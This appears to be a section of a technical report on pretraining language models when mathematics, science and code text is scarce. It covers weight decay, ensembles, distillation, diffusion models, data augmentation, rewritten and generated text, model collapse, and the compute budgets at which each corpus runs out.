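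Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. In the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, that setting shrank each parameter by at most 0.002% per step, and a strength of 1.0 by at most 0.02%. They trained similar sets of models at four strengths and refitted their formula to each set. The table shows P, the constant that sets the size of the repetition penalty, and E, the irreducible loss.

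| Weight decay | P | E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the penalty for repeating data by about 70%. For a fixed number of training tokens, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs, so this cut allows less than twice as many epochs. At 20 tokens per parameter, just under seven epochs with a weight decay of 1.0 have the same penalty as four epochs with 0.1.

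The rise in E shows that strong weight decay also makes it harder to learn useful things. In single-epoch runs, it increased the loss at every compute budget. It helps only when compute is very plentiful relative to text. With 100 million unique tokens, the fitted law predicts a lower loss with a weight decay of 1.0 than with 0.5 only above 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 370 times the compute-optimal budget for a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter. A weight decay of 0.5 needs roughly 60 to 120 times the single-pass budget to beat 0.1. Four epochs at the same ratio take only 16 times that budget, so by this law 0.1 is the best of the three settings for a developer who stops there.

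The team then used the law to choose models for 250 million unique tokens, and trained them. With 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, perplexity was 22.9 at the usual strength and 21.7 at 1.0. Doubling the compute worsened perplexity slightly to 23.1 at the usual strength but improved it to 20.3 at 1.0. The better model was also smaller, with 1 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, so it would cost less to run.

Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs together for each model size, using 200 million tokens of web text. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters to 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. With the usual weight decay, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With tuned settings, each larger model did better than the last, even at seven parameters per unique token, which is 140 times the Chinchilla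 ratio.

The largest tuned model matched what standard training would achieve with 2.1 times as much text. Standard training already repeated its text as many times as was useful, so this gain is in addition to the gain from repetition.

### Ensembles and distillation

With still more compute, a developer can train an ensemble of models on the same text and average their predictions. Each model starts from different random parameters and processes the text in a different order. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that a single model tends to learn only one of several clues that would each predict the right answer. Separately trained models learn different clues, so their average uses more of the information in the text.

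The table shows the losses that Kim and colleagues reached or estimated with 200 million unique tokens. All but the first are limits they estimated by extrapolating from curves fitted to the results of smaller models and ensembles.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard training, best model | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters each | 3.27 |
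| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles worked best when each member trained for about twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay. Each member then overfits a little, possibly in a different way from the others, and averaging their outputs cancels some of the errors.

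The team's estimate of a roughly fivefold saving in text comes from the last row, so it depends on curves fitted to the limits of other curves. The best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had the same effect as using 3.75 times as much text. If each model trained for 16 epochs, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 11,000 times the compute-optimal budget for a single pass through the same text.

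The estimated gain stayed above fivefold when the team repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest it would continue with more tokens. But 1.6 billion tokens is only about 1/300 of the half trillion tokens of permissively licensed code. The experiments are much closer in size to the supply of human-written formal proofs, which is roughly 200 million tokens.

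An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. *Distillation* avoids this by training one small model (the student) to imitate the ensemble (the teacher). Kim and colleagues had the teacher write text without any prompt, then trained a new student on a mixture of this text and the original corpus.

A student model of 300 million parameters, taught by an ensemble of eight models of the same size, reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly on the corpus. The student therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement while needing an eighth of the compute to run.

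More surprisingly, a single model could teach a better one of the same size. Both had 300 million parameters, and the student roughly matched the limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. Other researchers had found that models deteriorate when trained on their own output, but the original text in the mixture seems to have prevented that here. One explanation is that the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random starting point, much like an ensemble of two models.

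An advantage of distillation for a restricted corpus is that the text the teacher generates adds no general human writing if the teacher was trained only on mathematics, science and code.

In their test on mathematical web pages, Kim and colleagues started with a general model with 3 billion parameters and got better results from 4 billion tokens than from 73 billion. The scores suggest that better tuning explains part of the gain. The table gives the average score on three sets of mathematics problems.

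| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| With smaller batches | 34.5% |
| With smaller batches and repetition | 35.8% |
| With smaller batches, repetition and an ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

A batch is the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches accounted for about two fifths of the improvement over the original settings. The run on 73 billion tokens was not adjusted this way and might have scored higher if it had been. Stronger weight decay did not help in this test, perhaps because the model had already learned so much before the test began.

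### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model always predicts the next token from the ones before it, so a second pass through a text repeats the same prediction tasks. A *diffusion language model* gets new tasks on each pass. For every passage, the training procedure picks a random fraction between 0 and 1, hides that share of the tokens and has the model predict them from the remaining tokens on either side. To write text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over multiple steps.

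Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 ordinary models and 100 diffusion models with up to 2.5 billion parameters. They used 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens of English web text for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the ordinary models reached their lowest loss after 50 epochs and then got worse. The diffusion models reached a lower minimum loss after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting.

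The team fitted the effective-data formula to the diffusion models and estimated the constant R* at about 500, compared with about 15 for ordinary models. By this estimate, repeated text remains almost as useful as fresh text for up to 100 epochs when training diffusion models.

Diffusion models need a lot of compute to get that far. Earlier studies that trained models on each text only once found that diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary models to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that ordinary models performed better near the compute-optimal budget. Diffusion models overtook them only after many more passes through the data, at a compute budget that rises as a power of the number of unique tokens.

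The method therefore looks most useful for very small corpora. Training for 500 epochs on 100 million unique tokens means processing 50 billion tokens, which takes little compute. Doing the same with half a trillion tokens of permissively licensed code would mean processing 250 trillion, about eight times as many as Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1.

Kim and colleagues object that researchers who reported an advantage for diffusion models did not tune regularization. Prabhudesai's team used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout, while Kim's team found that ordinary models trained on little text did best with 8 to 32 times that value. Some of the advantage could disappear against better-trained ordinary models. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that they took their settings from earlier work on ordinary models, which may have favoured those models. Neither team compared carefully tuned models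 of both kinds, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

### Varying the input on each pass

Diffusion models also have practical drawbacks. They need many steps to write good text, handle passages of varying length awkwardly and lack mature software, according to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The team therefore tried to give ordinary models the same variety by changing the training text slightly on each pass, a technique called *data augmentation*. Prabhudesai and colleagues had already used such changes to trace the advantage of diffusion models to the many orders in which they predict tokens.

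Chen and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of filtered web text, or half a token per parameter. They tested every version on ordinary next-token prediction.

| Change during training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15% of the input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Hide 15% of the input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Present half of the passages backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
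| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Move the middle of a passage to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Replace 5%, present half backwards and sometimes predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement probably works better than hiding tokens because the model has to work out which tokens are wrong. The best combination lowered the loss by 0.21, but some hardly helped. For example, replacing 15% of the tokens while also predicting further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, close to the result with no changes. A distant token is already hard to predict, even when the nearby ones are correct.

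Developers often train code models on passages whose middle has been moved to the end, which teaches the models to fill a gap in an existing program. Chen and colleagues conclude that this does essentially nothing to reduce overfitting. However, the lowest loss with this method was 0.07 below the lowest loss with unchanged training. The loss then rose quickly and was higher than with unchanged training by epoch 40. The method may therefore be more helpful than they suggest if it is used for a moderate number of epochs.

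All of these runs used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual strength. Kim's team found that 0.8 worked best for a model of the same size trained on 200 million tokens. Weight decay and augmentation both limit memorisation, so augmentation might help much less when a model is already trained with strong weight decay.

Chai and Xiong changed how the tokenizer split the text. A standard tokenizer starts with small pieces and merges pairs that often occur together into longer tokens from its vocabulary. If it skips a random 5% of these merges, the model might see "parameter" as one token on its first pass through the text and as "param" and "eter" on the next. The same text then gives the model a different sequence to predict.

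They tested this on models with 45 million parameters and web text. The table shows the change in loss compared with standard tokenization.

| Epochs | Change in loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 higher |
| 4 | 0.010 higher |
| 8 | 0.022 lower |
| 16 | 0.154 lower |

Random re-tokenization therefore does harm at the roughly four epochs that most developers would choose. It reduces loss substantially at 16 epochs, but not enough to offset the 0.218 rise in loss between 4 and 16 epochs without the method. Training for 16 epochs with re-tokenization still gave a loss about 0.064 higher than training for 4 epochs without it. Re-tokenization also splits the same text into more tokens, which takes more compute.

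Switching the method off for the last fifth of training removed most or all of the harm at four epochs or fewer, but it also removed some of the benefit at 16 epochs. Re-tokenization may suit a developer who has to repeat a small part of the corpus many times, though Chai and Xiong did not test that.

### Evidence for code, mathematics and papers

All the gains above come from web text, except those in the mathematics test by Kim's team. Strong weight decay might help more with code, because models overfit code sooner. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay in their experiments on repeated GitHub code. Rerunning those experiments with several strengths of weight decay would show how much of the damage from repetition it can prevent.

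Random token replacement could work less well on code. A reader can usually spot a wrong word in prose, but a wrong variable name or number may produce a program that looks correct and behaves differently. The model would then learn to predict the original code from misleading context. The results probably apply better to scientific papers, which are closer to the web text in these experiments, except in passages with many formulas.

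### The faster fall in loss at OpenAI

The newest evidence on code comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports loss measurements for 13 of the company's base models, meaning models that have only been through pretraining. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki argued that developers should use base models' loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

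OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models had losses below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Step-by-step reasoning does not lower this loss, so the improvement comes from the base models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) takes the figures as evidence that pretraining still brings gains.

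In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Progress was uneven even before the change. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly as much as the slower trend implies for the whole period from 2022 to early 2026.

These figures show that OpenAI's models are getting better at predicting the company's code much faster than before, but they don't show why. Loss falls when a developer trains a larger model, uses more text, chooses text that is more like the test or finds a better training method. Compute would have to grow very quickly to produce this acceleration on its own, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. To attribute the improvement to data efficiency,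 outsiders would need to know each model's size and training compute, how many unique tokens it trained on and how many times those tokens were repeated.

The numbers are also hard to compare with other groups' results, because loss depends on the test code and the tokenizer. Luo and colleagues reached a loss of about 0.25 on another company's code with a model of only 2.3 billion parameters, but this does not show that their model is better than OpenAI's.

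Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges this. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.6, but about a fifth if it is 0.2.

Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that better text could be an important cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better datasets improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, while better models and training methods improved it by a factor of 3.7. They measured efficiency with general question-answering tests, not loss on code. The better datasets contained different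 text, collected more widely and filtered more carefully. A developer with a restricted corpus could copy the filtering but would gain less from a wider search of the web.

Better use of compute is another possible cause. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports that a model matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. The comparison used losses on private code, research papers and mathematics. Such a method makes training cheaper, but it helps a developer who has run out of text only if it also reaches the same loss with fewer unique tokens.

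## Rewritten and generated text as additional data

A developer who runs out of technical text can also have a language model write more. In several experiments, models learned more from papers, mathematics and code that another model had rewritten than from the original versions. Most of these results show that rewriting improves text a developer already has. When researchers measured the benefit of adding paraphrased text to the original, it was limited and shrank quickly as models grew.

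### Cleaning, rewriting and generating

Developers process text with language models in three main ways. Each has a different source of new information.

| Operation | Example | Source of new information |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Deleting page headers or repairing a broken formula | Almost none, apart from the model's guesses at damaged passages |
| Rewriting | Writing out the steps that a paper skips | The rewriting model's own training text, and the compute it spends on working out the steps |
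| Generating | Inventing an exercise and solving it | The generator's training text, and any outside check on the result |

A derivation can help a model learn even if it follows from what a paper already states and so adds no information. A model in training does only a small, fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may fail to work out the missing steps.

An outside check can supply information that the generator lacked. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for a task and exactly one passes the tests. If each program was equally likely to be the one, the test results provide about 10 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000). A proof checker can supply information in the same way for formal mathematics.

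Cleaning usually shrinks a corpus, but it can also make usable some documents that would otherwise be excluded. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a pretrained model to remove private or otherwise undesirable content from user-written text. A developer with a restricted corpus could try the same method on the acknowledgements in papers and the personal remarks in code comments.

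Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, find that when the training text and the target are of the same kind, choosing better text does not raise the best performance a model can reach. But it lets the model get there with less data, which is useful to a developer who is short of text.

### Scientific papers before and after rewriting

The Darwin-Science project by Qin and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on papers. It divides data processing into ten levels. At levels 0 to 3, developers collect documents, convert them to plain text and filter them. At level 4 a language model cleans the text, and at level 5 it fills in missing reasoning. The project has not implemented the higher levels, which would add background from cited works, then build working software environments and eventually simulated worlds.

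For level 4, the team gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B about 1,024 characters at a time. For level 5, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, took passages of 1,024 tokens and expanded phrases such as "it follows that" into full derivations. The team expanded only papers, partly because of cost. For a later project, daVinci-LLM, Qin and colleagues also used a version that GPT-OSS-120B had expanded.

| Version of the papers | Tokens |
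|---|---|
| Raw | 280 billion |
| Cleaned | 215 billion |
| Expanded by GPT-OSS-120B | 290 billion |
| Expanded by Qwen3-235B | 440 billion |

The three processed versions total 945 billion tokens, more than four times as many as the cleaned papers. Near-deduplication would probably keep much of this text because the wording differs, but all three versions describe the same research.

To test the processed text, the team trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 930 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code, leaving out scientific text. They then trained two copies of each model on 600 billion more tokens, one on the same mixture and the other on a mixture that was half processed books and papers. Across more than 20 tests, the science mixture raised the average score by 2.12 points for the smaller model and 2.95 for the larger. On questions about books and papers kept out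 of training, the gains were 5.60 and 8.40 points.

In a separate comparison, raw scientific text added almost nothing to the average score, cleaning added 0.38 points, and cleaning plus expansion added 1.36. On the same papers, expansion by Qwen3-235B added 1.27 points over cleaning, and expansion by GPT-OSS-120B added 0.75.

Raw papers and books were about as useful for these tests as the same number of tokens of additional web pages, mathematics and code, so the result does not mean that models learn nothing from raw text. Galactica also learned mostly from papers that no language model had rewritten.

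The science mixture improved some scores but not others. The larger model gained 7.0 points on a set of medical exam questions, but its score fell from 20.7% to 20.4% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and from 28.7% to 27.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The large gains on the team's own questions may be partly due to style, because Qwen models wrote both those questions and the expanded papers.

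The experiment also did not test a shortage of text, because the science mixture used about 200 billion tokens from papers, fewer than the cleaned papers contain. It therefore compares the quality of different tokens. It cannot show how much the expanded versions would add for a developer who has already trained on the cleaned papers four times.

Scores on the team's own science questions kept rising as the share of scientific text increased to 100%, which is mildly encouraging for restricted training. But the average score over all tests peaked when scientific text made up half of the mixture.

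### Refined mathematics and generated questions

Rewriting helped more with mathematics from the web. For daVinci-LLM, Qin and colleagues had Qwen3-235B remove clutter from the pages in MegaMath and Nemotron-CC-Math and reorganise what remained. This cut the number of unique tokens by a fifth, from 364 billion to 291 billion. In a comparison using 500 billion training tokens, the refined pages raised the score on MATH from 38% to 45%. The score on simpler word problems rose by only 1.4 points, and the average over 19 tests by 0.56.

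The full daVinci-LLM model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. After the first 6 trillion, the team found that increasing the proportion of code and scientific text brought little improvement. Replacing some of the text with question-and-answer pairs, mostly written by models, worked much better. Over the last 2 trillion tokens, the model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 22.0% to 62.8%, compared with 39.6% for OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

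Some of that rise probably reflects training on similar questions. The largest set of pairs, with 138 billion tokens, was generated from seed questions in existing test collections, including MATH itself. On GPQA, the finished model scored 32.4%, below OLMo 3's 37.1%.

Generated text can also run short. The team drew about 1 trillion training tokens from a pool of roughly 242 billion tokens of pairs, repeating each pair about four times on average. Only 26 billion of the pool's tokens were about code. In early tests, code scores fell sharply when pairs made up more than 30% of the mixture, and the team suspects that the model overfitted the small supply of code questions. After another trillion tokens of balanced training, a 70% share caused no such drop.

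The instructions given to the generator also make a large difference. *MegaMath* extracted questions and answers from mathematical web pages and had language models improve the solutions. It tested different versions by further training a model with about 1 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Filtered web pages from FineMath | 28.3 |
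| Question-and-answer pairs from an earlier project | 34.6 |
| New pairs, basic instructions | 39.2 |
| New pairs, with very simple explanations | 41.3 |
| New pairs, with simple and complete explanations | 48.8 |

Better instructions raised the score by nearly 10 points without any new source text, so a poor result with one set of instructions is weak evidence against generated text in general. These pairs also resemble the test questions in form. On a broader group of tests, the best version scored 23.6, compared with 19.6 for the web pages, a much smaller gain.

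### Rewritten code and tests

A model can rewrite working code for clarity, but it may change what the code does. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), Kazuki Fujii and colleagues took Python files from The Stack v2 and discarded those with syntax errors or poor style. A model with 70 billion parameters then rewrote the rest twice, first to improve names and formatting, then to make each file self-contained and its algorithms more efficient.

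The resulting dataset had about 16 billion tokens. The team trained an existing general model with 8 billion parameters on 50 billion more tokens, including either the rewritten code or Stack-Edu, a selection of educational code that no model had rewritten. The version trained with rewritten code solved 17 percentage points more of the short Python problems in HumanEval than the version trained with Stack-Edu. The filters checked syntax and style but did not test whether each rewritten program still behaved like the original.

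MegaMath used a model to turn mathematical web pages into short blocks, each containing an explanation, a formula, a program and the program's expected result. It removed programs that looked dangerous to run, then ran the rest and kept only the blocks whose programs ran without errors and gave the expected result. This produced 50.3 billion tokens, most of MegaMath's synthetic text.

In tests with one part code to seven parts ordinary text, a model trained on the checked blocks averaged 28.1 on mathematics problems to be solved by writing Python. The average was 19.5 with raw code and 20.6 with code that a model had translated into Python from other languages. The tests did not include unchecked blocks, so the gain may come mainly from the explanations rather than the checking. The check can also miss errors, because the same model writes the program and its expected result and can make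 the same mistake in both.

An existing program provides a more independent check. In 2021, Baptiste Rozière and colleagues at Facebook used software to generate tests for Java functions from GitHub. A model translated each function into Python and C++, and the researchers kept only translations that passed the same tests. Training on the surviving pairs produced better translations than earlier methods for every pair of languages they studied. Because these tests record what the original function does, including its bugs, they check whether a translation is faithful, not whether the program is correct.

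Translated code contains no new algorithms, but training on it may still help a model more than another pass through the original files. As described earlier, adding code in a second language usually helped a model more than repeating code in the first.

### The worth of a paraphrased token

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, applied the effective-data formula from the section on repetition to paraphrases as well as repeats. They also let R* depend on model size and on the number of unique tokens per parameter. In the formula, however many repeated or paraphrased tokens a developer adds to U unique ones, the added tokens are worth at most R* × U fresh ones.

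The team fitted the formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on up to 30 billion unique tokens of general text. A small general model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times as questions and answers, tables or other formats. The table applies the fitted constants at 20 unique tokens per parameter. Its last row is far outside the range of the experiments.

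| Parameters | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 × U | 35 × U |
| 100 million | 8 × U | 7 × U |
| 600 million | 4 × U | 0.7 × U |
| 7 billion | 1.5 × U | 0.03 × U |

For the 600-million-parameter model, one paraphrase of every document is worth about half as much as the same number of fresh tokens. With three paraphrases of each document, the average token is worth about a quarter of a fresh one. At this size, repeating the original text works better than paraphrasing it.

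Paraphrasing has a higher ceiling when text is scarcer. For a model with 7 billion parameters and two unique tokens per parameter, the same constants give a ceiling of about 1 × U, which would double the effective data. The ceiling for repetition would still be higher, at almost 4 × U.

These estimates are probably too pessimistic for a developer with a strong rewriting model. The paraphraser was small, and the more pessimistic forecasts are extrapolated. In the Darwin-Science experiments, a stronger rewriter gave better results, and the model with 7 billion parameters gained more from the processed text than the one with 3 billion. However, those experiments measured test scores after less than one pass through the papers, so they do not directly contradict the estimated ceilings.

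In other studies, too, generated text helped most as part of a mixture. In 2025, Feiyang Kang and colleagues found that training on web text mixed with about a third rephrased text could reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Training on only rephrased text was no faster. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding rephrased documents lowered loss on the original kind of web text. With suitable mixing and repetition, the models did not overfit as the number of rephrased versions grew.

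*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, by Qin, Dong and colleagues, is the most relevant scaling study for mathematics. Their system extracts concepts from existing documents and recombines them into new questions, which a model then answers. They trained existing general models on this text, and the gains began to level off at about 300 billion tokens. They estimate from fitted curves that a model with 8 billion parameters would reach its best result at about 1 trillion tokens, and one with 3 billion at about 4 trillion. Because these models were already pretrained, the figures may not apply to a model trained from scratch.

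Generating the text also takes compute, which Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis leave out of their budgets. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters for each token, so reading about 180 billion tokens of papers and writing 440 billion takes roughly 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than three times the compute needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model once on the expanded papers, but about 15% of what a 70-billion-parameter model would need. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that, with another method, generation's share of total compute also fell as the model grew, from 26.7% at 400 million parameters to 19.2% at 1.1 billion.

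### Model collapse

A common objection to generated text is that models get worse when trained on other models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this effect, called *model collapse*, widely known in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models produced less varied text with more errors.

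One cause is that rare patterns disappear by chance. If a pattern occurs in one document in 10,000 and a model writes 10,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. The next model then has no example to learn from. Each model's errors also pass into the training text of its successor.

The experiment discarded all or most of the original text at each step, which no developer has a reason to do. Keeping even 10% of the human text made the damage much smaller. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested adding each model generation's output to all the earlier text. In their experiments with small language models, loss rose from one generation to the next when new text replaced old, but stayed roughly level when the text accumulated.

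They also explained the difference mathematically for linear regression. When each generation replaces the last, the error from noise after n generations is n times the error of the first. When data accumulates, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total and adds at most 1/n² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the error stays bounded.

Keeping the original data prevents runaway deterioration, but it does not make generated text as good as human text. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in 2024, again for simplified models, that a small fixed share of flawed synthetic data can leave an error that no amount of additional data removes. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse in language models trained on rephrased web text, but they did find some of the predicted patterns when the training data included textbook-style text that a model had written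 from scratch.

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Ferbach and colleagues showing that models trained repeatedly on selected output converge on whatever the selection rewards. If developers keep only generated programs that pass tests, later models should get better at passing tests. Those models might also lose styles and methods that the tests do not reward, so developers would still want to keep human-written code in the training data.

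### Knowledge from outside the corpus

Nearly every rewriting model in these studies was trained on general human text. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so when the model fills in a missing step in a physics paper, it may draw on textbooks, forums and encyclopaedias outside the restricted corpus. The 440 billion tokens it wrote can be added to that corpus only if the developer's rules allow such outside knowledge. They would be excluded under a rule that every token must derive from mathematics, science and code alone.

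A looser rule could accept any text about technical subjects, whether a person or a model wrote it. Even under this rule, some rewriting adds material that the restriction is meant to exclude. One set in the daVinci-LLM data contains 74 billion tokens of conversations, including debates and lessons between a teacher and a student, rewritten from 52 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The analogies in the expanded papers may also refer to everyday human life.

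Generated text might also pass on traits that are harder to see. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up another model's preferences by training on number sequences the other model generated, with no apparent connection to those preferences. The effect appeared when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model, so a restricted model trained from a new random starting point should be less exposed to it.

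A developer can avoid outside knowledge altogether by training the generator only on the restricted corpus. Rozière's translation system is a small example, since its models learned from GitHub code and the tests came from running that code. The self-distillation experiments in the previous section follow the same principle but used web text.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run the largest test of this approach in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. They find pairs of related documents in a corpus and train a model to write the second document when given the first. That model then writes many new documents, and the developer trains on these together with the originals. The new documents are more than paraphrases, because the model tends to pick out a central idea and write a different text around it.

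Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens. With the same amount of training, their method did better than repeating the original text and achieved up to 60% of the improvement a model gained from 20 times as much unique text. This is the strongest evidence that a corpus can supply useful new text without help from a model trained on other data.

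The experiments used general web text, which covers the same subjects many times in different words. Technical text also contains related documents, such as papers on one problem or programs that do the same job, so the method might work there too. A developer who applied the restriction to technical text strictly would also have to train the component that finds related documents on that text alone. Generated code could be tested automatically, but most new scientific explanations would have no comparable check.

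## At what training budget each corpus runs out

All the mathematics, science and code that researchers have collected, used once, would support a compute-optimal training run of about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest general models had passed that limit by March 2023. Repeating the text and adding generated text might raise the limit about twelvefold, but the largest training runs grow by that much in roughly a year and a half. Most specialised models use far less compute, and there is enough text for many of them.

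### Each corpus used once

A corpus of D unique tokens runs out at a training budget of C ≈ 6 × D² / k FLOP, where k is the number of training tokens per parameter. The training version of The Stack v3 has 4.9 × 10¹² unique tokens, so at 20 tokens per parameter it runs out at 6 × (4.9 × 10¹²)² / 20, or about 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Corpus | Unique tokens | Budget at k = 20 (FLOP) | Budget at k = 150 (FLOP) |
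|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs written by people | 0.2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| All formal proofs | 1.5 billion | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Openly licensed papers, books and web mathematics | 96 billion | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 3.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Permissively licensed code | 500 billion | 7.5 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²² |
| All openly licensed text | 600 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Collected papers, books and web mathematics | 567 billion | 9.6 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |
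| The Stack v3 | 4.9 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 × 10²³ |
| All collected text | 5.5 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The right-hand column matters mainly for code, since about 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable assumption for papers and books.

The training budget a corpus can support grows with the square of its number of tokens, so the corpora differ far more in the compute they can support than in size. The formal proofs that people have written would support only about one 26-millionth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

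Code makes up 90% of the collected text, so adding all the papers, books, web pages and proofs to The Stack v3 raises the training budget by only a quarter. If a developer limits code to half of the corpus, it will contain 567 billion tokens of science and mathematics and the same amount of code. The budget then falls to about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the budget for all the collected text.

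### Adding repetition and generated text

If four epochs on a corpus were as good as one epoch on four times as much fresh text, the corpus would run out at a training budget sixteen times larger. That is two years of growth if compute quadruples every year. Repeated text is usually less useful than fresh text, so the table below also shows a more cautious case.

All the budgets in the table assume 20 tokens per parameter. The columns make these assumptions:

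- **Full value:** the developer trains for four epochs, and a repeated token is worth as much as a fresh one. The useful tokens are 4 × U and the budget rises 16 times.
- **Half value:** the developer trains for four epochs, and a repeated token is worth half a fresh one. The useful tokens are 2.5 × U and the budget rises 6.25 times.
- **Half value plus generated text:** generated text adds as much as one more fresh copy of the corpus. The useful tokens are 3.5 × U and the budget rises 12.25 times.

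| Corpus | Full value (FLOP) | Half value (FLOP) | Half value plus generated text (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All formal proofs | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Permissively licensed code | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²³ | 9.2 × 10²³ |
| Collected papers, books and web mathematics | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| All openly licensed text | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The Stack v3 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |
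| All collected text | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

Counting repeated text at half the value of new text is close to what the repetition experiments suggest for code at this ratio, and slightly pessimistic for prose. The assumption about generated text is much less certain. Paraphrases by a weak model might add almost nothing, while formal proofs and tested programs could add more than one more copy of the corpus would.

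These budgets are the compute that runs on fresh text would need to reach the same loss. A run with repeated text needs more, because the model still has to process every repeat. In the half-value case, the developer uses about 10 times the single-pass compute to match a model trained on fresh text with 6.25 times the single-pass compute.

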